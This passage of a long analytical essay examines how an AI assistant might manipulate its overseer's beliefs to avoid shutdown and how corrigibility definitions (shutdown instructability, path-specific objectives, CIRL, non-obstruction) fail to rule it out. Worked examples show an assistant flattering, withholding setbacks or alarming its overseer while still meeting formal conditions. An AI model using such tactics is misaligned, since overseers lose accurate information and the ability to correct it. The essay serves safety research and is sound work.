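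The same effect explains an odd result with context swapping, the remedy that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed. Context swapping moves each recommender to a different group of simulated users at every step, so that another recommender benefits from any change it causes. The simulation has only 20 groups, and recommenders eventually return to earlier ones, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it. Preferences drifted less at first because the constant changes slowed learning. But the variety also kept the networks from fitting one group too closely, which eventually made them more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

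This experiment is good evidence that removing an incentive is not the same as preventing harm. It doesn't show how much real people's preferences drift, because the researchers wrote the rule that makes users like what they see. They also couldn't calculate a corrected score, as they had for barging, because they didn't claim to know which preferences users should have.

### The argument for safety, premise by premise

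Applied to an overseer, the case for removing incentives runs as follows:

1. The assistant has no instrumental control incentive over the overseer's beliefs.
2. If it has no such incentive, its influence on her beliefs is not aimed at them.
3. Her beliefs are stable, so influence not aimed at them is unlikely to harm them.
4. Therefore, the assistant is unlikely to harm her beliefs.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of the first premise for path-specific objectives. In the diagram corresponding to such an objective, no chain of arrows runs from the action to the delicate state, so an agent optimal for the objective has no incentive to control that state. This depends on the designers including everything delicate in Z. In Armstrong and Gorman's game, the designers protect the player's ranking of weapons but leave out the skill that changes with it. A predictor that relies on skill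 then steers the game towards the same manipulative choice.

The second premise is true by definition for Farquhar and colleagues, who count influence as intentional when the system has an incentive over the variable it influences. But this makes "not aimed" a very broad category, which includes the effects of random actions, the by-products of skilled optimization for something else, and, if the analyst defines the agent narrowly, the Q-learner's finely tuned influence.

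The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Fumbling won't open the puzzle box, but a system that optimizes for a related goal may repeatedly press the right spots. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a user who finds radicalizing content the most interesting. A recommender that simply serves her current interests would radicalize her.

### Are an overseer's beliefs stable?

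Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability might be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. They hypothesize that political beliefs are relatively stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

The overseer in our example fits neither description. Her beliefs can't be isolated from the reports, because the reports exist to change them. Her beliefs also aren't subject to competing influences, since the weekly report is her only source of information about the project.

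Stability also has to mean something different for an overseer than for a voter. If no report could change her mind, her beliefs would be very stable, but she would be useless. Her beliefs need to respond to evidence without moving away from the truth when the assistant is pursuing some other goal.

Small errors in an overseer's beliefs can accumulate even when the assistant has no incentive to affect those beliefs. Suppose each report moves her estimate of the probability that a project will finish on time 2 percentage points away from what the facts justify, and nothing corrects the errors. If the errors are equally likely to go up or down, they partly cancel out, and the typical total error after 25 reports is about √25 · 2 = 10 points. If they all go up, because the assistant always leaves out setbacks to save space, the total is 50 points.

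Designers can test for this by giving some overseers the assistant's reports and others the raw test results, then asking both groups how likely the project is to finish on time. If the first group is consistently more optimistic than the facts justify, the overseers' beliefs are unstable under that assistant's reports. If the groups agree and are both accurate, the designers have learned only about the reports they tested. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one example can show that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. A system could accidentally harm anything it could harm on purpose, if it happened to take the same actions. They conclude that stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees.

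This evidence suggests that an overseer's beliefs may not be stable when she depends on one source. Designers can make them more stable by giving her other sources. If she also sees the test results directly, or hears from an engineer who has read the code, she can notice that the assistant's reports leave out setbacks. This protects her without giving the assistant any information about her. It works less well for matters she can't check elsewhere, such as whether the assistant's plan for next month is realistic.

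### What each version has to know about the person

Farquhar and colleagues' three ways to estimate the delicate state need different information about the overseer.

| Version | Beliefs used in the calculation | Is a forecast of her beliefs necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What she would believe if the assistant followed a trusted default policy | Yes, including how she would respond to reports that it never sent |
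| State baseline | What a rule predicts from her current beliefs and the state of the project | Yes, but only of how her beliefs usually develop |
| Fixed state | What she believed at the start | No, a record is enough |

The researchers consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three. To compute it in the recommender simulation, they calculated how users' preferences would have developed if the recommendations had been random. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive at every step. For the fixed state, they used each user's initial preferences. The policy baseline slowed the drift only marginally more than the other two, so forecasting users' preferences under random recommendations added little in that simulation.

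The recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks is an example of the fixed-state version, because it uses a frozen model of the user's original preferences. Such a model goes out of date. If the assistant's designers record the overseer's beliefs in January and she learns in March that the client has changed the deadline, the assistant will plan for an overseer who still expects the old deadline. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend this version when the delicate state is unlikely to change much.

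When the designers update the record, the value used in the calculation must not depend on the action they are scoring. Suppose they record her beliefs again every Friday and give the assistant credit for an early report when later rewards go up. The early report affects the later records, which affect those rewards, so the assistant again has an incentive to influence her.

Even in the fixed-state version, the designers need both a record of what she believes and a way to work out what someone with those beliefs would do. In the simulation this was easy, because the recorded preferences *were* click probabilities. In the barging example, they needed to know only that a person on the path blocks it. For a real overseer, they would have to predict whether someone with her January beliefs would press the button in a given week. A record of past reports and presses might be enough, but such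 a record is already a simple human model.

The running assistant doesn't have to contain this model. In the simulation, the estimated preferences affected only the scores used to select networks. The networks learned what each type of user clicks on, but they never had to forecast how users' tastes would change. Designers could likewise use a detailed model of the overseer during training and leave it out of the system they deploy, although the system might still learn some of the model's information through training.

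A harder problem is that nobody can observe the situation a path-specific score describes. To score a soothing report over several weeks, designers need to know what would happen if the work went as it does after the soothing report but the overseer's beliefs developed as they do after the default report. The two never happen together. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, although designers can calculate them in a simulated world. A poor estimate doesn't restore the incentive to influence the overseer, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the assistant's action. But it can lead the assistant to choose badly, because the assistant plans for an overseer whose beliefs differ from the real one's.

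Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose using records of past interactions with recommenders to learn how users' preferences change. They argue that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing how to change its users, so designers should estimate those changes before they deploy it. This requires predicting how people would respond to an algorithm that nobody has used yet. According to Carey, the method infers unobserved opinions from gradual shifts in what users do over long sequences of interactions, and it works under one set of natural assumptions. A platform has such sequences for many users, but an assistant that sends one report a week gives its designers only about fifty observations of its overseer in a year, so they would probably have to fill the gaps with data about other people.

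## Defining non-manipulation by the overseer's judgement

With a path-specific objective, designers protect the overseer's beliefs by estimating what she would otherwise have believed. Carey and Everitt let her beliefs change and instead require that she still ask for shutdown whenever she should. By this standard, an assistant's reports are acceptable if they leave her able to stop the right projects.

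### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In Carey and Everitt's model, U is the value of the outcome for the human who can request shutdown, on a scale where 0 is neutral. They set three conditions:

1. **Obedience:** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1
2. **Vigilance:** if E[U | info] < E[U with shutdown | info], the human requests shutdown
3. **Caution:** E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0

An obedient system always shuts down on request, along with any other programs it has started. As in causal indifference, "do" means something outside the model sets the request, so the condition also covers requests the human would never make.

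In the formula for vigilance, "info" is everything the human has observed when she decides. She is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given that information, shutdown would be better for her than what the system will actually do. She may also request it when she doesn't need to. The system must ensure vigilance, which means never putting her in a position where she should request shutdown but doesn't.

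The caution requirement stops an assistant from avoiding shutdown by making it harmful. Without this requirement, an assistant could rewrite the company's payroll software to fail as soon as the assistant stops. Shutdown would then be worse than carrying on, so a vigilant overseer wouldn't need to request it.

Carey and Everitt call a system that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable", and prove that its expected value for the human is at least 0. Wherever shutdown would be better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient system complies, so she gets the value of shutdown. Everywhere else she gets at least that much. On average, therefore,

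E[U] ≥ E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0.

### A plain report and a flattering one

Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. If it continues, it is worth +2 to the overseer if it is good and −4 if it is bad. Stopping it is worth 0. The assistant's report is still her only view of the project. After a plain report, she stops every bad project and no good ones. After a flattering report, she notices that something is wrong with only one bad project in five, and stops only those. She can expect

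- plain report: 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 = 1
- flattering report: 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · (−4)) = −0.6

The flattering report breaks vigilance. Of all projects, 50% are good and 40% are bad ones that look fine to her. When she notices nothing wrong, continuing is therefore worth

(0.5 · 2 − 0.4 · 4) / 0.9 ≈ −0.67,

and she should stop the project. She lets it continue because she doesn't know that the assistant flatters. Carey and Everitt calculate the expected value from the system's actual policy, not from what the human believes about it, so an overseer can fail to be vigilant through misplaced trust alone.

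### What vigilance excludes and what it leaves open

Carey and Everitt are most concerned about a powerful system avoiding shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. They argue that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't influence the human in these ways. A system that arranged for shutdown to do serious damage would breach caution, while one that only bluffed about the damage would breach vigilance if the bluff kept the human from stopping a bad project.

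Their claim about withheld information is too strong, however. Suppose a bad project costs the overseer 2 instead of 4. When she notices nothing wrong after a flattering report, continuing is now worth

(0.5 · 2 − 0.4 · 2) / 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

She is vigilant because she is right to let the project continue, given the information she has. But the assistant's report hides four out of five bad projects from her, so she can expect only 0.2 instead of the 1 she would get with plain reports. The assistant avoids shutdown by withholding information and still meets all three conditions. Vigilance limits how much she can lose from such a report, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from giving it.

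The assistant could also frighten her by writing an alarming report about every project. She would then stop them all and end up with 0. An overseer who asks too often still counts as vigilant, so this assistant passes too. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system might manipulate someone into being vigilant, as long as it does enough good to make up for the harm.

They also do not rule out manipulation unrelated to shutdown. A system can influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as letting it continue is still better for her than stopping it. In their example, a system cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Our assistant could report plainly on a good project and use guilt to get computing time, which leaves the overseer worse off by 0.5. The project would still be worth 1.5 to her, so she would have no reason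 to stop it.

The ban on manipulation in the 2015 definition of corrigibility covers all these cases. It also covers failed attempts that leave the overseer's vigilance intact, such as a misleading report that she sees through. Carey and Everitt's definition is narrower, but it is easier to test because an inspector doesn't need to know what the system intended or how it works inside.

### Would she still be in control if she changed her mind?

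A system can produce a good outcome without leaving the overseer in control, by guessing what she wants and ignoring what she says. In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a stricter test called non-obstruction. The test covers a range of changes in what the overseer wants, each with a matching change in how she behaves. A system is non-obstructive if, after each of these changes, she is at least as well off with the system as she would be if it shut down.

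Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every situation where she was vigilant before the change.

One half of the proof follows the earlier argument about expected value. For the other half, suppose that in some rare situation the overseer should ask for shutdown but doesn't. Then suppose we change her values so that letting the system run in that situation would be arbitrarily bad for her. She still doesn't ask, so she would have been better off with shutdown. A rare act of disobedience leads to the same result. This is why the conditions must hold with certainty, not just with high probability. The theorem does not depend on caution, because non-obstruction compares the system with shutdown, however bad shutdown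 may be.

Carey and Everitt's running example, the chatbot trained to keep users talking, shows what the test adds. The chatbot could leave the user's judgement alone and do as she asks, which is worth 1/2 to her on average. Or it could manipulate her, work out what she really values, and do the opposite of what she says. The manipulative chatbot still shuts down whenever that would be better for her, a property Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. Together with caution, this property is enough to make a system beneficial. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would be worth −1 to her, while shutdown would be worth 0.

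### An indifferent assistant can still flatter

Whether the assistant flatters its overseer depends on its own rewards, which need not match her interests. Suppose the assistant earns 0 if she stops the project. If the project continues, it earns 10 after a plain report and 11 after a flattering one, perhaps because it gets a bonus when readers like its reports.

An ordinary assistant takes into account how likely it is to be stopped. The project continues 50% of the time after a plain report and 90% of the time after a flattering one, so it compares 0.5 · 10 = 5 with 0.9 · 11 = 9.9 and writes the flattering report. An indifferent assistant acts as though nobody will stop it, so it compares 10 with 11 and also writes the flattering report.

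If flattery takes extra work, so that the assistant earns only 9.5 when the project continues, the two assistants part ways:

| Reward if the project continues after flattery | Ordinary assistant (plain, flattering) | Indifferent assistant (plain, flattering) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5, 9.9: flatters | 10, 11: flatters |
| 9.5 | 5, 8.55: flatters | 10, 9.5: reports plainly |

The ordinary assistant flatters the overseer whenever the reward for flattery exceeds 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.56, and the indifferent assistant does so only when the reward exceeds 10. Indifference therefore protects her when the reward is between these two values. Above 10 it gives no protection, even though the assistant gains nothing from keeping the button unpressed and stops whenever she presses it. The assistant flatters her for the extra point and damages her judgement as a side effect.

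Carey and Everitt's counterexample to indifference, their Example 25, has the same structure. A human is equally likely to want an AI system shut down or kept running. She requests shutdown exactly when she wants it if the system leaves her alone, but may fail to request it if the system manipulates her. The system gets slightly more reward from manipulating her even when she makes no request, so a system with utility indifference manipulates her and then obeys whatever she asks. When the manipulation keeps her from requesting a shutdown she wanted, the outcome is worth −4 to her. On average, the policy is worth −1/4 to her, less than the 0 she would get from shutdown. A system with causal indifference chooses the same policy.

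### The bridging assumption

Carey and Everitt's proofs that indifference can lead to safe shutdown therefore need an assumption about the human. For utility indifference, they assume that any first decision that maximizes normal reward when there is no shutdown request also leaves her vigilant. They also assume that the system can still shut down after that decision, that a request is always possible but never certain, and that shutdown does no harm. Under these assumptions, if the penalty for continuing to run after a request is large enough, the system obeys every request she makes.

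Causal indifference requires less, but some obedient policy has to exist. The system then avoids decisions that would leave it unable to obey. It also obeys requests that the human would never make. But the proof still assumes that the best policy under this objective leaves her vigilant, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption.

In our example, the assumption holds when flattery scores 9.5 and fails when it scores 11, though the overseer, her button and her weakness for flattery are the same in both cases. To check the assumption, designers have to work out which report will score highest and then find out how she responds to it. Inspecting the button isn't enough. With hundreds of possible reports, the highest-scoring one may be a report they never thought to test.

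The bridging assumption is close to Farquhar and colleagues' assumption that a delicate state is stable.

### Why the definition has to mention the person

Suppose the assistant works for two overseers. One misses most bad projects after a flattering report, as before. The other ignores the tone, recalculates every figure, and stops every bad project. The assistant's rewards are 10 and 11 with both, so an indifferent assistant flatters both. Flattery costs the trusting overseer 1.6 on average and the careful one nothing. This supports a general argument:

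1. Whether a report leaves an overseer vigilant depends on how she responds to it.
2. Two overseers can respond differently to the same report when everything else about their situations is the same.
3. A rule that doesn't refer to the overseer's response has to treat the two cases alike.
4. Such a rule therefore either permits a report that makes one overseer miss bad projects, or forbids a report that does the other no harm.

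A designer could accept the last option and forbid more than necessary, for example by requiring the assistant to send only the raw test results in a fixed format. This rule contains no information about the overseer and may well protect her. But the designer chose the format because he expects people to be able to judge a project from it, and he may be wrong about a particular person. A manager might not be able to interpret a table of test results that an engineer would easily understand.

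The argument holds for definitions and proofs, because stating what non-manipulation is, or showing that a rule achieves it, requires referring to the overseer. Carey and Everitt accept this when they describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of a system and a particular human. Whether the running system needs a model of the overseer to behave well is a separate question.

They also propose an algorithm that builds the overseer into the objective. The system maximizes its reward, but only over policies that satisfy all three conditions with certainty. This would stop our assistant from flattering the trusting overseer even if flattery earned a reward of 1,000. But the system must be given the probability that she stays vigilant under each policy it might choose.

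### The objection that nobody can supply the human's utility

That probability depends on U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt themselves object that if designers knew U, they could build a system that maximizes it, and the overseer's instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility is also supposed to protect people when designers are mistaken about what is valuable, which it can't do if it works only when they are right.

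Suppose the designers believe that a bad project costs the overseer 1, when it really costs her 4. By their calculation, continuing after a flattering report is worth

(0.5 · 2 − 0.4 · 1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67

when she notices nothing wrong. They conclude that she is right to let the project continue, and the constraint permits flattery. In reality she can still expect −0.6.

One can reply that vigilance doesn't require the overseer's whole utility function, only a comparison between continuing and stopping in the situations she might face. She may not be able to put a number on any project, yet still know that she would stop one with a serious security hole. With her help, designers could list the problems that would make her stop a project, then check whether the assistant's reports make her overlook them. The list would be incomplete, but designers could write it without knowing how much she values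 everything else.

Designers could also replace her true utility with the decisions she would make after seeing everything the assistant knows, and compare those with her decisions after the assistant's report. In the example, flattery changes her decision on 40% of projects, and the designers can discover this without assigning a value to any project. But if she would misjudge a project even with full information, the comparison won't reveal the mistake, and the proof that the system benefits her no longer applies. This limitation seems acceptable if the aim is to protect her judgement from the assistant, since the assistant doesn't cause her remaining mistakes.

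Carey and Everitt mention several existing methods that might approximate vigilance without full knowledge of human values. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, developers could train a system to spell out the consequences of its plans, and researchers could use interpretability tools to detect lies. For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest penalizing large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the non-obstruction theorem requires the human to be vigilant with certainty.

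### Why a model of the person is not enough

If non-manipulation depends on the person, an obvious approach is to have the system model her and serve her interests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in 2016. In CIRL, the system tries to maximise the person's utility, which it has to learn from her behaviour.

CIRL handles the report example well. The assistant's reward is now the overseer's, so it reports plainly, which earns 1 rather than −0.6. A bonus for pleasing readers wouldn't change its choice.

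This depends on the assistant having accurate beliefs about her. Suppose a flattering report also cheers her up, which is worth 0.1 to her. If the assistant wrongly believes that she spots every bad project regardless of tone, it expects her to get 1.1 with flattery and 1 without, so it flatters her and she ends up with −0.5.

Carey and Everitt's Example 26 shows that a system with this objective may manipulate a person even when it has an accurate model of how the manipulation works. The person is equally likely to prefer any of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and tells the system which she prefers. If the system leaves her alone, she reports her preference accurately. If it manipulates her, she names the next number up, with 0 following 2. The system can predict this shift and reverse it, so when she prefers option 0 and says "1", it gives her option 0.

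Under these payoffs, manipulation followed by this correction gives her slightly more than the 2/3 she gets if the system leaves her alone and does as she asks, so a CIRL system manipulates her. It can do this only because it has a human model, which it needs to decode her answer.

The example also includes another person, whom manipulation shifts in the opposite direction. (One sentence in the paper describes this person as always reporting accurately, but the figure caption and the solution both require a shift.) When this person prefers option 0, she says "2". If the system expects the original person, it adds two to her answer, wrapping back to 0 after 2, and gives her option 1. It gives her the wrong option whatever she prefers, and the result is worth −2/3 to her. If the system expects her but is dealing with the original person, the original person does equally badly. A system that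 doesn't manipulate and does as it is told earns 2/3 for either person.

The example is artificial and requires manipulation to bring the person some small benefit, but many kinds of influence do, such as a report that spares an overseer some worry. The example shows why good intentions and a detailed human model don't guarantee non-manipulation. The objective rewards the system for how things turn out for the person, regardless of whether her own judgement brought it about. Once her words no longer mean what they seem to, she also can't use them to correct the system's mistake about her.

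Uncertainty about the overseer's values could in principle make such a system defer to her. Carey and Everitt prove a result of this kind for cautious systems that control their own shutdown and shut down when they should, but not indiscriminately. If such a system can't rule out that she would prefer shutdown, it has to leave her vigilant and follow her request, because it has no other reliable way to find out what she prefers. However, their proof that CIRL shuts down when it should assumes that the system has already learned her values. The two sets of assumptions are hard to satisfy at once.

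### How two recent proposals treat manipulation

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) splits the system's objective into five parts, weighted in this order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and sends only true messages. Nayebi also bounds how often a system breaks these rules when it has learned the five parts imperfectly.

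None of the five parts is about manipulation itself. The closest is truthfulness, which gives the system +1 if every sentence it sends is true of the world and its own observations, and −1 otherwise. What the reader comes to believe doesn't affect this score, so the true but manipulative report that 80% of the tests pass would score +1. The penalty for large effects doesn't obviously help either, since Nayebi's examples of what it should preserve are the ability to shut the system down and the system's power supply.

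The assistant's choice between a plain report and a flattering one made of true sentences therefore depends only on the task reward. If this reward matched the overseer's utility exactly, the assistant would report plainly. Nayebi suggests using an ordinary reward learned from human or AI feedback, which could easily be higher for a report that people enjoy reading. If so, the assistant would get four out of five bad projects approved, even while waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, and writing nothing false.

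Nayebi proves that the design benefits the human, but only by assuming that she is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the system to ensure vigilance. Nayebi calls this assumption mild, but the assistant's own reports can make it false. The assumption also brings back the human's true utility, although Nayebi presents the design as needing no access to it.

A multi-step version of the game adds a meter that tracks gradual loss of human control. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designers set according to the action's risk. The designers could extend the meter to persuasive reports, but they would first have to decide which reports persuade improperly.

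Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, instead propose training AI models whose only overriding goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to understand, correct and control them. Such a model would accept shutdown and changes to its goals without resistance, deception or manipulation. Potham and Harms assume that the model will represent its principal, and plan to compare ways of doing so, including a written description in its instructions, an external memory, and changes to the model's internal numbers. They would test each for accuracy and resistance to tampering.

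They explain manipulation mostly through short stories, labelled as showing right or wrong behaviour. In one, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes him worse at correcting the agent. The agent could secretly give him a drug that removes his desire to drink, and it expects that he would later be glad of it. It decides not to, partly because secretly drugging him might shift power from him to itself. Instead, it explains its concern and offers him the drug openly, and he refuses, as it had predicted.

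Requiring vigilance alone wouldn't rule out the secret drug, because the drug would probably make the principal better at noticing when to stop the agent. His later approval wouldn't show that giving him the drug was acceptable, since the drug would have helped produce that approval. The story protects the principal's say over his own preferences, which Carey and Everitt's conditions don't.

In another story, armed men ask the agent where its principal is, and it misleads them without telling an outright lie, so checking only whether each sentence is true could miss the deception. Potham and Harms label this behaviour correct because it protects the principal and the agent tells him about it immediately afterwards. The agent's duty not to mislead is therefore much stricter towards its principal than towards others. But an agent that can mislead strangers with careful wording also has the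 skill to mislead its principal, and only its goal stops it from doing so.

The paper points to earlier work by Harms for a mathematical measure of corrigibility, but Harms has since withdrawn that measure as seriously flawed. The stories don't need a formula, but a model has to generalize from them. A reader can see that the secret drug resembles a report designed to calm an overseer. Potham and Harms propose experiments to test whether a trained model would treat the two alike, but report no results.

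## The case for keeping knowledge of people out of the system

Designers could try to build AI systems that have too little information about people to be able to mislead their overseers, instead of relying on the systems' goals to prevent it. In 2019, Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that safety researchers should put more effort into such systems, alongside designs that learn from people.

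As far as it concerns manipulation, their argument has four premises:

1. Hiding things from people, deceiving them and exploiting their mistakes are all easier with a psychological model of them.
2. The first very capable AI systems may contain faults that their designers haven't noticed.
3. A faulty system still acts on what it knows, so its faults are more dangerous if it knows a lot about people.
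4. Human approval of a system's work is better evidence that the work is good if the system knows little about what humans approve of.

They conclude that, other things being equal, a system is safer with less information about people. They don't consider the argument decisive.

### Faults act through what a system knows

A psychological model of the overseer would help our assistant work out what she overlooks and how she will respond to its actions. If it knows that she skims appendices, it can report a security hole in one, where she is likely to miss it. An assistant without that information might also report the hole in an appendix, but only by chance or because its template has an appendix for security.

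Although no designer would want the assistant to use such a model against her, a design mistake could make it do so. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a wrong sign in the objective, which makes a system minimize what it should maximize. A system meant to maximize the number of solved puzzles would then avoid solving them, whereas a system whose objective is an accurate model of what people want would work towards what they want least.

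Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind, accepts the point about manipulation but not this example. The example assumes that designers will give a general-purpose optimizer a fixed description of human values that they can never correct, and he doesn't find this picture compelling. The premise can hold without the example, because a much smaller fault would be enough. Suppose the designers forget to compensate our assistant for being shut down. The assistant then gains from every report that soothes the overseer, and the harm depends on how well it can tell which reports will do that.

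### Why independent audits are worth more

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking a powerful AI system to design public transport for a new city. The designers first run it on invented city data, and it produces plans that look reasonable, supported by arguments and measurements. If the system has no model of human approval, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has one, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to the people who would judge it.

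Suppose our overseer reviews the assistant's plans for the coming month. Half of the plans are good, and she approves 90% of those. If the assistant knows only about software, she also approves 20% of the bad ones. When she approves a plan, the probability that it is good is

0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.2) ≈ 82%.

Now suppose the assistant has learned what she likes to see in a plan, and she approves 80% of the bad ones:

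0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The overseer reads as carefully as before, but her approval is now hardly better evidence than a coin toss. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of what the student knows about the subject.

An audit can never be completely independent. Shah points out that a system whose work matches people's preferences must have some information about those preferences. He agrees that less independent audits increase the risk, but he thinks getting the training method right matters far more.

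Designers can also fit a system to their own judgement without giving it a human model. If they find a flaw in a plan, they debug the system and test the new version, and they stop when a plan passes. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. Suppose the system has a deep fault that makes all its plans bad, the debugging never touches that fault, and each new version has a 20% chance of getting a bad plan past the overseer. The chance that at least one of ten versions succeeds is

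1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than optimization inside the system, which happens more often. Designers may test ten versions in a year, whereas an assistant with a model of its overseer can test a thousand drafts on that model before the overseer reads one. But training on human ratings also applies this pressure many times, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments in which such training taught language models to mislead people.

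### Approved models of minds

A design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, would build such a restriction into the system itself. The "behaviorist genie", described on Arbital, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user and models minds only in ways its designers have approved. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and Yudkowsky thinks this might be enough to achieve some things that would change the world's prospects.

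He outlines two ways to build one. A system that can modify itself would need to notice when a problem is turning into one about minds, and pass it to one of the approved models. Alternatively, designers could use an algorithm that they fully understand and that doesn't improve itself, and shape it so that it is never good at modelling people.

The system would also have to recognize when it is modelling something that people only partly affect. If our assistant predicts how many bugs next month's code will contain, it is partly predicting how tired programmers behave before a deadline. Blocking that prediction makes the assistant worse at its job, but allowing it gives the assistant the beginnings of a model of people.

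Yudkowsky considers an exception that would let the system better model some of its programmers' intentions, as long as the model isn't good enough to manipulate them. Even a tally of words and button presses could be good enough for that, so the limit may be very low.

People could instead approve every new topic before the system models it, but this would take constant attention. If the system asked once a second to model something new about humans, people would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

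The restriction also has major drawbacks. It would rule out obvious ways for the system to learn what people value, even when it only needs to interpret a command. Designers would still have to solve most of the problems of corrigibility, though Yudkowsky hopes the restriction would make them easier.

### Hiding people from a system in training

Paul Christiano considered a more limited use of ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Suppose developers train our assistant to answer questions about the project, and score an answer as correct if the overseer thinks it is. The assistant could get full marks either by answering from its own information about the project or by predicting what the overseer would say and repeating it. These two policies differ only when the overseer is wrong, for example about a security hole she can't see. Christiano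 calls the second one the instrumental policy, and it may be easier to learn than honesty if the assistant already has a good model of the overseer.

An assistant with no information about people couldn't reuse a human model in this way. Christiano agrees, but doubts that developers can build one, because the things people make reveal how people think.

He also describes how the same failure could happen even if information were hidden. The assistant could learn to translate its own picture of the project into the overseer's, because the questions and answers used in training already contain enough information to work out hers.

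Christiano's broader worry is that hiding information from an AI is "security through obscurity", which relies on an attacker not knowing how a system works. Designers would have to keep a fixed set of facts from an AI that is getting better at working things out. He prefers methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training, although he might return to hiding information if everything else failed.

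It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. One method considered in the discussion of Christiano's post is to train a second system, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first system's internal states, and then train the first system until the adversary fails. This works for a secret random number, because the adversary can't predict the number. But facts about human nature are the same every time, so the adversary can learn them and answer without examining the first system. If researchers prevent this by limiting how much the adversary can learn, the first system may be able to hide its knowledge easily.

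### Is modelling people close to manipulating them?

Kumar and Garrabrant write that modelling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space", the space of possible systems. A small error in a system that models people could therefore make it manipulate them.

A critic of the essay replied with the example of a data scientist at a police department who wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives don't waste time on the others. The critic's point was that it would be absurd to forbid this model just because it is similar to one for planning the perfect crime.

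The example shows that information about people is not enough to make a system dangerous. The police model has information about which cases detectives fail to solve, but it takes no actions and has no goal that a crime would serve. Our assistant chooses its own words and may get more reward if it keeps running, so information about the overseer could be the only thing it lacks to be dangerous.

Two years after the essay, in a conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave "close" a different meaning: an inspector would find it hard to tell modeling people from manipulating them. This worried him more than the possibility that a system that models people would spontaneously begin to manipulate them. He suggested that with twenty years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that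 models a person to do its job properly from one that models her to manipulate her.

This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't assume that all reasoning about people is dangerous. It also fits the 80% pass rate, which either an honest assistant or a manipulative one could report. If a system should have no model of its overseer, an inspector who finds one doesn't need to work out what it is for. But she must be able to find it, and current methods detect only what researchers think to look for.

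### Close oversight reveals how people think

Shah's main objection is that such a system would have to do without the closest kind of human oversight. Developers can train our assistant on results, for example by rewarding it when its code passes automatic tests. This feedback contains almost no information about people. They can also have the overseer read the assistant's reasoning and mark the steps that seem sensible to her. Her marks help them catch bad reasoning before it leads to bad results, but also reveal to the assistant how she thinks.

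Without feedback on its reasoning, a system has to discover how to reason on its own, a process that Garrabrant and Shah compare to evolution. It might get the right results in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant accepts that this danger is real, but argues that it differs in kind from the danger that inspectors can't recognize manipulation, so researchers should try to reduce both. He doesn't claim to know which is greater. Shah would still put his effort into human oversight, which he guessed was over a hundred times more likely to lead to a plan that works.

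They agree more about which tasks AI should do. Shah thinks that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up), but add only 1% in a marketing system, because marketing is already about people. He supports steering AI towards science and engineering and away from sales.

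A weekly report, like marketing, is meant to change what a person believes. Writing code is more like physics, so designers could separate the two tasks. One system, trained on automatic tests, would write the code, and a simple program would send the overseer the test results in a fixed format. The overseer would lose the explanations a well-informed assistant could give, but the system with an interest in continuing would no longer choose the words she reads.

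Such a division isn't always possible. Shah describes the problem in bits. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the remaining ways a system could behave, so twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of about a million. The most useful systems need a great many bits, and a system that has them understands people well, even if no part of it is labelled a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They write that even if researchers had a safe system that could prove any theorem, it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to bring about a good future.

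A much more capable system might also infer what people are like from its surroundings. Shah thinks it would have reason to do this if it wanted more resources.

### A fault that ignorance conceals

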